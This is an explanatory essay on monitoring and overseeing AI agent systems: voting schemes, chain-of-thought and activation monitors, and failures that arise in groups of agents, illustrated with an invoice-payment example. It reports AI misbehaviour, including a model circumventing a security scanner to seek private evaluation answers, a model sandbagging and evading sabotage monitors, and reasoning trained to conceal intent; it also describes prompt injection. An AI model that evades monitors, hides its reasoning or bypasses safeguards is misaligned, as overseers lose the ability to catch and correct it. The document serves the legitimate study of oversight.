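Each extra vote of lead takes about one more answer per step and makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer. Requiring a larger lead helps only while *p*, the chance that the model gets a step right, is above one half. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time, the right answer wins with probability 16% at a required lead of *k* = 4, and a larger lead lowers that probability further.

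The steps also have to be small. An agent that gets a single step right 99% of the time gets 1,000 steps in a row right about once in 23,000 attempts. Copies of that agent that each handled 1,000 steps would therefore almost never agree on a correct answer. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that giving each agent 1,000 steps would make the million-step task more than 10,000 times as expensive as giving each agent one step.

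### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. The player can move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier experiments had found that leading models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed completely with more.

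The new system, MAKER, used a separate agent for each move. Every agent received the rules, the previous move, the current position and a fixed strategy. The strategy was to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move with another disk. The agent returned its move and the resulting position, which the system gave to the next agent. All agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), because these often came from confused reasoning.

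MAKER solved the puzzle without a single mistake. The model's error rate on ordinary short answers was around one in a thousand. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success, so one successful run is about what the theory predicts. It shows that a fairly weak model can be very reliable on a very long task, although a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out long tasks, not to find the solution.

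No person had to check a million moves, because the system checked the copies' answers against each other. The copies settled nearly all steps within a few votes, so a person monitoring the system could look at just the steps where the copies took longer to agree.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes before the right answer won. Each copy of the model was given a list of the disks on each peg, ordered from bottom to top. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model read one list from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. These errors were not independent, because something about that position caused the same model to err repeatedly.

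If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. Without strict filters on length and format, both were wrong on many more. In an earlier trial on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong twice, but a trial of that size can easily miss a few bad steps in a million. If the copies were right only 40% of the time on even one step, the chance of completing the whole task at *k* = 4 would fall from 99% to 16%.

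### From correct steps to safe ones

Meyerson and colleagues think that extreme division could also make AI safer. Besides the benefits of limited access, they expect that independent agents on each step would have less chance to collude and that small models would be less dangerous than large ones. They did not test these ideas. In their experiment, nobody tried to deceive the agents, and no agent had a reason to choose a wrong move.

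Voting removes mistakes that vary from copy to copy, but not a mistake that most copies make, which is what an attack usually causes. Suppose a forged invoice fools the approver 90% of the time. If the company has copies of the approver vote until one answer leads by three, the forgery succeeds 99.9% of the time. The copies would also agree quickly, so a monitor that looked for disagreement would find nothing unusual. The same would happen if the model tended to choose a harmful action, because every copy would share that tendency.

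Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each copy or using different models. Both should help with accidents like the list that the copies read backwards. Different models would also help against forgeries to the extent that different things fool them, but rewording is unlikely to remove a preference that all the copies share. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of the general principle that dividing work and cross-checking it can keep errors from building up. Its main theory doesn't cover open debate between agents, where messages can be confident and persuasive but wrong, and much of what agents in a company write to each other is closer to debate than to a move in the Tower of Hanoi.

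The puzzle also came with a known strategy and a known division into moves, and each position had exactly one right move. Some of the invoice work is like this, such as checking whether the amount on the form matches the order. But sensible people might disagree about whether to accept a supplier's excuse for a late delivery.

In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues had agents work out for themselves how to divide a task. Some agents proposed ways to split multiplications of large numbers into simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals and the results. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is progress on finding ways to divide tasks, but the test only used problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide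 this way.

Assembly lines show that people can divide a lot of complicated work well. But dividing work may fail as a method of oversight if even one important part can't be divided, because someone still has to judge that part whole. Ought ran into this problem with film reviews. In one review, a long paragraph about a character's miserable encounters made the film sound good although no single sentence did, so no short quotation could have shown a judge the paragraph's effect.

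Even when a task divides cleanly and every step is correct, the result may be harmful. One agent could list the suppliers the company pays most often. Another could look up the largest payment that needs no human approval, and a third could draft a polite notice about a change of bank account. All three requests have honest uses, and a reviewer who saw only one of them would have no reason to object, but together they are most of a plan for fraud. Factored cognition makes this harder to notice because it deliberately gives each worker a task that can be understood without knowing its purpose, so a worker could contribute to a fraud without knowing it.

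Lightman and colleagues ran into a harmless version of this problem. Early in their project, some solutions got stuck in long series of reasonable steps that hardly brought the answer closer. In mathematics, people can at least check the final answer to see whether the steps led to a solution. To find out whether a series of reasonable steps amounts to fraud, someone has to look at the plan that connects them, and that plan may be as hard to judge as the original task.

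## What a monitor can see in a single system

If one agent handled all three requests in the bank-account fraud, the requests would all appear in the same trace. A monitor that read the whole trace could see where the steps were leading, and might find the plan written out in the agent's reasoning.

### One trace and one context

One trace also makes the sequence of events easy to see. If the single invoice agent pays an invoice before looking for a matching order, the trace shows it. In the divided system, a monitor has to line up the matcher's and payer's logs to detect this.

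A single agent has all the information for its decision in one context, the text the model can use when it writes its next step. When the agent approves a payment, that context contains the email, the order and any white text hidden in the invoice. A monitor can read the same text and judge whether the decision makes sense. In the divided system, the approver has only a form, so if the form is wrong, a disastrous approval looks the same as a sensible one.

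OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where it helped to see a model's whole sequence of actions. OpenAI was using the model internally, and it can work alone for hours, days or even weeks. On one task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked it, and the model got past the scanner in a series of steps. According to OpenAI, each step could look acceptable on its own. But the model wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner.

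OpenAI paused the model and added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the misses to be minor. The company gives no detection or false alarm rates, but says it has since had to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### Reading the reasoning

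*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) defines a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and other relevant information and flags anything suspicious or potentially harmful. For the invoice agent, the monitor would read the invoice, the agent's reasoning and the proposed payment, then return a flag or a score. The company could then block the payment or have a person review it.

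The reasoning can reveal intent because developers mostly reward models for their final answers. A model therefore learns to make its answers look good. Training shapes the reasoning mostly through the answer it leads to, so there is less pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. Models that fell for a prompt injection have written sentences such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that reads this before the bank executes the payment can stop the transfer.

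Korbak and colleagues also argue that models sometimes have to write out their reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the later layers can return to the earlier ones only as written text, so a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before has to go through the chain of thought. On easier tasks a model may still write its reasoning down, but it doesn't need to, so a monitor can't rely on it doing so.

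A group including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning fragile. They wanted developers to measure how well people can monitor each model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them before releasing the model. One danger is that developers train the reasoning to look good. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues as showing that penalising bad content in the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. Process supervision, which rewards reasoning steps that people endorse, may therefore improve the reasoning or only make it more pleasant to read.

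Korbak and colleagues also cite Baker's experiment as evidence that monitors can catch more misbehaviour from reasoning than from actions alone. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, measured the difference with agents that tried to complete a hidden side task during their main job. When the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, access to the reasoning raised the detection rate by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. The monitors also caught Claude very often without seeing its reasoning, which left less room for improvement.

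### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had another model answer questions about what Astra had done, and varied what this monitor could see.

| Monitor | What it sees besides the inputs | Score on Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
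|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Chain of thought | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions only | Tool calls, their results and final outputs | Higher |
| Full context | Chain of thought, tool calls and outputs | Lower at most lengths of output |

The score combines both kinds of error. In its simplest form, it is

$$\text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})$$

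The invoice monitor from the first section, with rates of 90% and 1%, would score 0.89. A monitor that flags every run would score zero, and one that flags half of all runs at random would score 0.25. OpenAI adjusts the calculation for some tests. Not all of the tests involve misbehaviour; some measure only whether the reasoning mentions a hint that influenced the answer, or the steps that led to a solution.

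Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better on average than monitors that saw only actions. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter, less informative reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Astra can also do much more than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from reasoning in text. The argument that hard tasks force a model to reason in text still holds, but it now applies to fewer tasks.

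In a few tests, longer reasoning didn't help. On health questions that included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently. Its final answers, though, acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. A chain of thought can therefore leave out something that affected the result. It may still be useful, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, because a monitor needs evidence of a particular behaviour, not a complete explanation of the answer. If the invoice agent writes that it will skip the order check, the company should investigate, whatever the real cause.

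Astra is also much better at controlling its own reasoning. OpenAI measures this by telling a model how to write its chain of thought, for example entirely in lowercase. In chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Only a model or two earlier, OpenAI had found that models were poor at controlling their reasoning and had concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk for monitoring. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the link between this kind of control and monitorability depends on the task and the test. Astra's increase is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how many harmful runs a monitor would miss.

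OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and in some sabotage tasks it occasionally got past OpenAI's internal monitors. Monitors with access to its actions caught far more sabotage than monitors with access only to its reasoning. When OpenAI gave a monitor access to everything and set it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms, it missed almost none. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text.

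These results suggest that a company should monitor both an agent's actions and its reasoning. Many destructive actions are suspicious even without the reasoning. But a payment to a fake supplier looks the same whether the agent made an honest mistake or knew the supplier was fake, and the reasoning may be the only evidence of which happened.

Astra is harder to monitor, but OpenAI released it anyway because it judged the model to be better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The lower count is encouraging, but some of the difference could be misbehavior that the monitor missed.

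The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. They list five conditions for this kind of monitoring. The model must need its written reasoning, and the text must be readable and match the model's actual computation. The monitor must then detect harm, and do so better than it would by seeing only the model's actions. None of the three developers publishes measurements for all five conditions, and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests they do publish.

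Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra changed so much. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times, allowing more computation before the model writes anything. Some safety experts worried most that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the report, and OpenAI says in the system card that it is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the jump in control.

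Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the idea on small open models. They gave one model the answer to each question as a hint and told it not to mention the hint. When they increased the number of loops from four to eight, the model's monitorability score on logic questions fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. But the score changed little on five of the eight tasks, and looped models did no worse overall than ordinary models of similar size. Looping may have contributed to Astra's decline, but there is little evidence that it did.

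### Looking inside the network

A developer can also try to interpret the network itself. For each token, a network uses weights fixed in training to compute long lists of numbers called activations. The designers of the divided invoice assistant know what the matcher is for because they gave it a role and an interface, but nobody does this for the parts of a network. Training adjusts billions of weights to improve the model's predictions, whether or not the result makes sense to people, and many neurons end up responding to things that match no human concept. Researchers suspect that one cause is superposition, in which a network approximates the calculations of a much larger and tidier network.

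Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to train networks that would be easier to interpret from the start. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed every part of the network that the model could do without. The circuit that remained was about 16 times smaller than the one in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

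The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and a later part of the network copies that information to the place where the text ends. A different circuit works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that long lists would dilute this average and correctly predicted that the model would make mistakes on them. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. An overseer would want to be able to predict failures from a model's internal workings in this way.

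*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights make sense even one at a time. In these small networks, the connections work a little like the interfaces of a divided system. But Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple. They say sparse networks are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also have early results from using a linked sparse network to explain an ordinary one, which may be the more practical use.

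Many large models already use a design called a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Although these models are divided internally, their experts have no contracts or readable messages for a monitor to check. The models are also not sparse in Gao's sense, because nearly all their weights are nonzero.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked with ordinary models and looked for the part of the activations that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model goes on to say. For layer ℓ, they calculate

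$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *h* with the subscripts ℓ and *t* is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text. The other *h* is the list at the final layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts, so it captures what the model is generally disposed to say, not just its next word in one text. Multiplying a list of activations by this matrix and then applying the model's normal last step gives a ranked list of words.

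When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. It also showed the model recognising a prompt injection in search results. In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared even when the outputs didn't contain them, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought, which makes sense after Astra.

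The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and it cannot read most of what the model represents. Someone also has to interpret the words it finds. An invoice agent that checks carefully for fraud would probably have "fraud" and "trick" in its activations routinely, so a monitor that raised an alarm on those words would be wrong nearly every time.

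### More text than a person can read

Even an honest trace is useful only if someone reads it. METR (2025) collected agent runs for testing monitors and needed accurate labels for the runs that contained misbehaviour. People reviewed 2,690 of the runs. METR believed the other 8,229 were harmless but did not check them thoroughly, and it estimates that 6% of them, nearly 500 runs, are mislabelled.

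Long runs make this worse. If a single agent wrote a million words in a week, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read them all, and would have to remember on Friday what the agent did on Monday. In practice, a program reads the trace and a person sees only the alarms. Having everything in one place then mainly helps the program, and the person depends on its error rates. The divided invoice assistant may well produce more text in total, but a person can check its short forms without reading the reasoning behind them.

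### Using the same tools on several agents

A company with full access to all of a divided system's agents can use all these tools on each agent. The reader, the matcher, the approver and the payer can each have a chain-of-thought monitor. If all four run on the same model, one Jacobian lens works for all of them, because researchers calculate it once per model.

The reasoning will probably reveal less, though. In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did better when the chain of thought was longer, and an agent with a very small job, such as the payer, has little to reason about. If several agents carry out a long plan together, some of the reasoning that a single agent would have had to write down may pass between them as messages. A monitor can read these, but messages in a fixed form leave little room for either plotting or explanation. This is an inference from tests of single runs, and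 it is worth testing directly.

Dividing the system also removes the single context. A monitor that reads only the approver's trace has no access to the original email. Combining the agents' traces can restore some of that context.

Many companies don't have full access even to a single system. The invoice company probably rents its model, and developers often withhold the raw reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought. Davies and Bearman note that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train on the reasoning and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Reading activations requires access to the network itself, so the company would need an open model or the developer's help. Complete visibility is therefore mostly an advantage for developers who monitor their own models. For a company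 that rents one, the forms and logs of a divided system may be the best record it can get.

When agents have different owners, each owner can use most of these tools only on its own agents. If a supplier's agent disputes a deduction, the invoice company can see the messages it sends and anything it does on the company's own systems. It can't see the agent's reasoning, its activations or the tools it uses elsewhere. The company therefore sees less than OpenAI's actions-only monitor does. The two firms could agree to share their traces, but the supplier has a good reason to refuse, because its agent's reasoning may include the lowest price the supplier would accept.

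## Why agents that pass their own checks can fail as a group

A company that can read every agent's trace may still miss a failure if it judges the traces one at a time. For example, each of the invoice company's three payers can keep to its contract and send the same supplier $4,000, but the total of $12,000 breaks the daily limit.

A better monitor on each payer would not solve this, because no set of separate tests on the three payers' daily records can all pass exactly when the company keeps its $10,000 limit. If only one payer sends the supplier money on a given day, and it sends $4,000, the company has kept its limit, so that payer's test must pass. The same is true for each of the other two payers. On a day when all three send $4,000, all three tests therefore pass, even though the company has paid $12,000 and broken its limit.

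### Rules for one agent and rules for the group

Separate tests are enough only for a rule *G* that has this form:

$$G(r_1,\ldots,r_n) = g_1(r_1)\wedge\cdots\wedge g_n(r_n)$$

Each *r* is one agent's record, and each *g* is a test that reads only that record. A designer can check whether a rule has this form by combining records from different permitted days, as in the example. If any combination produces a forbidden day, no set of separate tests is equivalent to the rule.

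| Rule | Records that settle it |
|---|---|
| No payment exceeds $5,000 | The payment itself |
| The payer never opens the mailbox | The payer's trace |
| No payment goes out before the matcher has found an order | The matcher's and the payer's traces, with times that agree |
| No order gets paid twice | The records of all payers since the date of the order |
| No supplier gets more than $10,000 a day without human approval | The day's records of all payers, plus the human approvals |

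The single agent can also have this problem. If it handles each invoice in a separate run, three of its runs can make the same three payments.

Designers can sometimes turn a rule for the group into a rule for one agent. The company could let each payer send a supplier at most $3,333 a day, which keeps the total below $10,000 whatever the other payers do. But this limit would also cause false alarms, because a payer would refuse an ordinary $4,000 invoice even if the supplier received nothing else that day. The company could instead give all of a supplier's invoices to the same payer, whose own record would then contain every payment that counts toward the $10,000 limit. Checking each agent separately would then be enough, as long as nobody else can pay the supplier.

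### Promises that depend on other promises

Conditions like "as long as nobody else can pay the supplier" are easy to forget. Computer scientists keep track of them with a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy, and separately Cliff Jones, developed early versions around 1980 for programs that run at the same time and affect each other. Checking every combination of what such programs might do quickly becomes impossible, so someone using the method checks each program alone and records what it needs from the others.

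The notation ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩ means that the component *M* guarantees *G* as long as its surroundings satisfy the assumption *A*. The simplest rule for combining two components is:

$$\frac{\langle \text{true}\rangle\; M_1\; \langle A\rangle \qquad\quad \langle A\rangle\; M_2\; \langle G\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\; M_1 \parallel M_2\; \langle G\rangle}$$

If both statements above the line hold, so does the one below it. "True" means a component needs no assumption, and the two vertical bars mean the components run together. In the example, *M*₂ is the payer that handles all of a supplier's invoices, and *G* is the daily limit. *A* is the assumption that nobody else can pay that supplier. *M*₁ is the bank connection, which makes *A* true by rejecting requests from anyone else. A reviewer can therefore check the payer and the bank connection separately. But if a manager can also pay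 suppliers by hand on the bank's website, *A* is false, and the company may exceed its limit even though the payer passes every test.

Hyland and colleagues want this kind of theorem for bounded agents. This result also means that an agent's contract should list what the agent relies on others to do, as well as what it must do itself.

The method is harder to apply when the agents' assumptions are circular. Suppose the approver promises to release a disputed payment once the matcher has closed the case, and the matcher promises to close the case once the approver has released the payment. Both can wait forever without breaking a promise, leaving the supplier unpaid.

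Some circular promises are sound, though. Suppose the matcher and the approver each promise to send only genuine order numbers as long as they have received only genuine ones so far. If there are no false numbers at the start, whichever agent sent the first one would be breaking its promise. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out the general conditions for this kind of reasoning in the 1990s. Roughly, it works for promises that nothing bad has happened yet, because someone has to be the first to break them, but not for promises that something good will happen eventually.

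Verification tools can prove statements of this kind about many ordinary programs, but nobody can yet prove them about a large language model that reads invoices, so the company would have to rely on measured rates. If five agents each keep their promise in 99% of runs, all five keep it in at least 95% of runs, even if their failures are related. But this holds only for runs like the ones the company tested, and a fraudster will look for different ones. The safest arrangement is therefore for ordinary software, such as the bank connection, to guarantee the assumptions that matter most.

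### Weak links and tight coupling

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon asked when someone can reasonably study the parts of a system separately. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are much weaker than the interactions within them. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms. Someone studying one room can ignore the others over a few minutes, but over a day needs to know only their average temperatures.

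The daily limit works in much the same way. The payers hardly affect each other from one minute to the next, and over a whole day only their totals matter. A monitor can enforce the limit with one number from each payer, without reading their reasoning. But this depends on the links between the agents being weak, which they aren't if three payers leave notes for each other in a shared folder.

Some tasks are also easier to divide among agents than others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget equal. On financial analysis, where different agents can study company filings, news and operations separately, teams with an orchestrator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a Minecraft crafting task, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team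 scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. These results measure performance, not safety, but a task that needs constant exchange between agents also gives a monitor more to follow.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system with two properties will sooner or later have serious accidents, however careful its operators are. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that operators did not expect and cannot immediately see. The second is tight coupling, which means that events follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices add complexity of their own, a concern that applies to adding another agent to check the others.

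Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control disagreed with Perrow. They found organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents, helped by constant training and people who checked each other's work. Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so we can't use it to decide whether a particular group of agents is safe enough. It does suggest that loosening the coupling would be an easy precaution for the invoice company. If the bank connection holds all payments until five o'clock, someone has most of a day to notice the three payments of $4,000.

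The engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its individual parts. Nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve. She also distinguishes safety from reliability, because an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which the engineers knew could happen, and that the software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

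Leveson recommends starting from the harm and asking which part of the system is supposed to prevent it. The invoice company would find that no part is responsible for enforcing the daily limit. Such a gap is easy to see when someone has already written down the limit, but the method helps less with a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses agents' goals to sort the ways a group of them can fail. Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate, as when two payment agents each leave an invoice for the other to pay. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. For example, a company's agent and a supplier's agent might argue over a deduction until the supplier stops delivering. Collusion happens when agents cooperate in ways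 people don't want, as when the agents of two competing suppliers raise their prices together.

Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures:

| Risk factor | What it means | Example at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A supplier's agent hides that a delivery was short |
| Network effects | A small change to the agents or their connections changes the whole group | One payer gets access to a folder that all the others read |
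| Selection pressures | Training or customers' choices reward bad behaviour | The company keeps whichever approver clears invoices fastest |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | A supplier's agent pads its invoices because the approver cuts them, so the approver cuts more |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others believe | The supplier won't ship before payment, and the company won't pay before delivery |
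| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a group with new goals or abilities | Three innocent requests add up to a plan for fraud |
| Multi-agent security | Groups give attackers new openings | An instruction hidden in one invoice spreads from agent to agent |

Under emergent agency, they point to research suggesting that models which seem safe one at a time can do harm in combination.

The list is useful for finding gaps in a safety review, but it doesn't show how likely each risk is. Much of it also concerns open populations of agents. A company that owns all the agents and gives them the same goal has little reason to worry about conflict between them, but it still has to worry about miscoordination and errors that spread through the network.

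### Group bias among unbiased agents

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that does not appear when each member is tested alone. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports one of the clearest experiments on it, in which 24 copies of a language model played a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a group.

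The groups still agreed on one letter, and with three of the four models they did so within about 15 rounds. Any letter would have worked equally well, but some won more often than others. The researchers then reduced the choice to Q or M and tested each model alone with an empty memory. Llama 3.1, one of Meta's models, chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 attempts, which is consistent with chance, and the other models showed no significant preference either. Yet groups of every model favoured one of the two letters.

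In Llama 3.1, the preference came from how agents reacted to their memories. Choices were still balanced overall in an agent's second round, but by the third, agents chose M 56% of the time. An agent that had played M and met Q, and then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. The two rates would have been equal in a model with no preference. More experienced agents then passed the small preference on to newer ones, and it grew until the group agreed.

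The individual agents were therefore biased, but only in their reactions to certain memories, so a test with an empty memory could not find the bias. A more thorough tester could give a single agent every possible memory. That is feasible with two letters, when there are only 1,024 ways to fill five rounds, but with ten letters there are ten billion. An invoice agent's memory contains free text, so testers could try only a tiny sample of the possible memories and could easily miss a bias like this.

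Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it would take to make the group switch to it. The share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any of these added agents. If approvers learned from each other's decisions, one compromised approver might change what all of them accept, and tests of the other approvers would not show how easily this could happen.

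Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, questioned whether the experiment shows a new social convention. They argued that the simulation's code makes agents keep the last letter that matched, so agreement is hardly surprising. They also suspected that the models were reproducing material about such games from their training data. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a match.

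In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that the models' advice assumed a single opponent. If each pair had followed that advice and stuck to its first match, the group would have kept many different letters. Knowledge of the game also wouldn't explain why groups favour M, or why a few agents that won't switch letters can overturn an agreement.

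The reply is convincing on the group bias, which matters most for monitoring. A company also has little reason to care whether its agents' habit is new or came from training. The experiment shows that testing agents individually can miss a group's preference. The more serious limitation is that agreeing on a letter is harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how often groups doing real work develop harmful preferences.

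The connections between agents can matter as much as the agents themselves. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents discussed political issues, chose whom to talk to, and split into opposing camps. In a random or fixed network, one camp's opinions came to dominate instead. No test of a single agent could have predicted which outcome would occur, because that depended on the network.

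### How errors spread

Ordinary mistakes can spread through a group, like the habit Flint Ashery and colleagues studied. Kim and colleagues measured how mistakes spread in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. Independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. Decentralised agents debated each other, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and direct contact between workers.

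| Structure | Tasks solved | Rate of coordination failures | Error amplification in the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | Not applicable | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 0% | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.8% | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 3.2% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 12.4% | 5.1 |

The last column has attracted the most attention and is easy to misread. Kim and colleagues describe it as an estimate, based on the text of the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent. They failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as the single agent, which failed on 53%. It is unclear what the estimate means for independent agents, which had no coordination failures. Once the researchers took other differences into account, the estimate did not help to predict success.

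In the other columns, teams that joined their answers together without checking them solved clearly fewer tasks than a single agent, while the other teams solved about as many. Agents working alone forgot or left out relevant information in 16% to 25% of cases, and an orchestrator reduced this to 8%. But the teams also misunderstood messages or lost track of who was doing what, errors a single agent cannot make. These errors were worst in the hybrid teams, where agents had the most ways to communicate.

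*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple theory of why checking helps. Suppose *n* agents each do one piece of a job and get it wrong with probability *p*, independently of each other. An orchestrator catches a share *d* of the errors, and the job fails if any error remains. The chance of failure is then

$$1-\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n \;\le\; n\,p\,(1-d)$$

If four agents are each wrong 1% of the time and nothing checks their work, the job fails 3.9% of the time. If the orchestrator catches three quarters of the errors, the rate falls to 1.0%. Without checking, a group of *n* agents can fail up to *n* times as often as one agent doing one piece. This comparison is a little unfair to the group, because a single agent doing all the pieces would also have *n* chances to go wrong.

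This theory leaves out errors that agents pass to each other. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models these like an infection. At each step, an agent that holds a false belief passes it to each contact at a rate β, and agents correct the belief at a rate δ. A false belief that starts small will grow if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where *A* records who talks to whom and ρ(*A*), its largest eigenvalue, measures how strongly the group is connected. If everyone talks to everyone, ρ(*A*) is one less than the number of agents. Suppose that β is 10% and δ is 30%. In a group of three, the left side is 20% and the error dies out. In a group of five it is 40%, and the error spreads. The agents are identical in both groups and would get the same result on any individual test of how well they correct mistakes.

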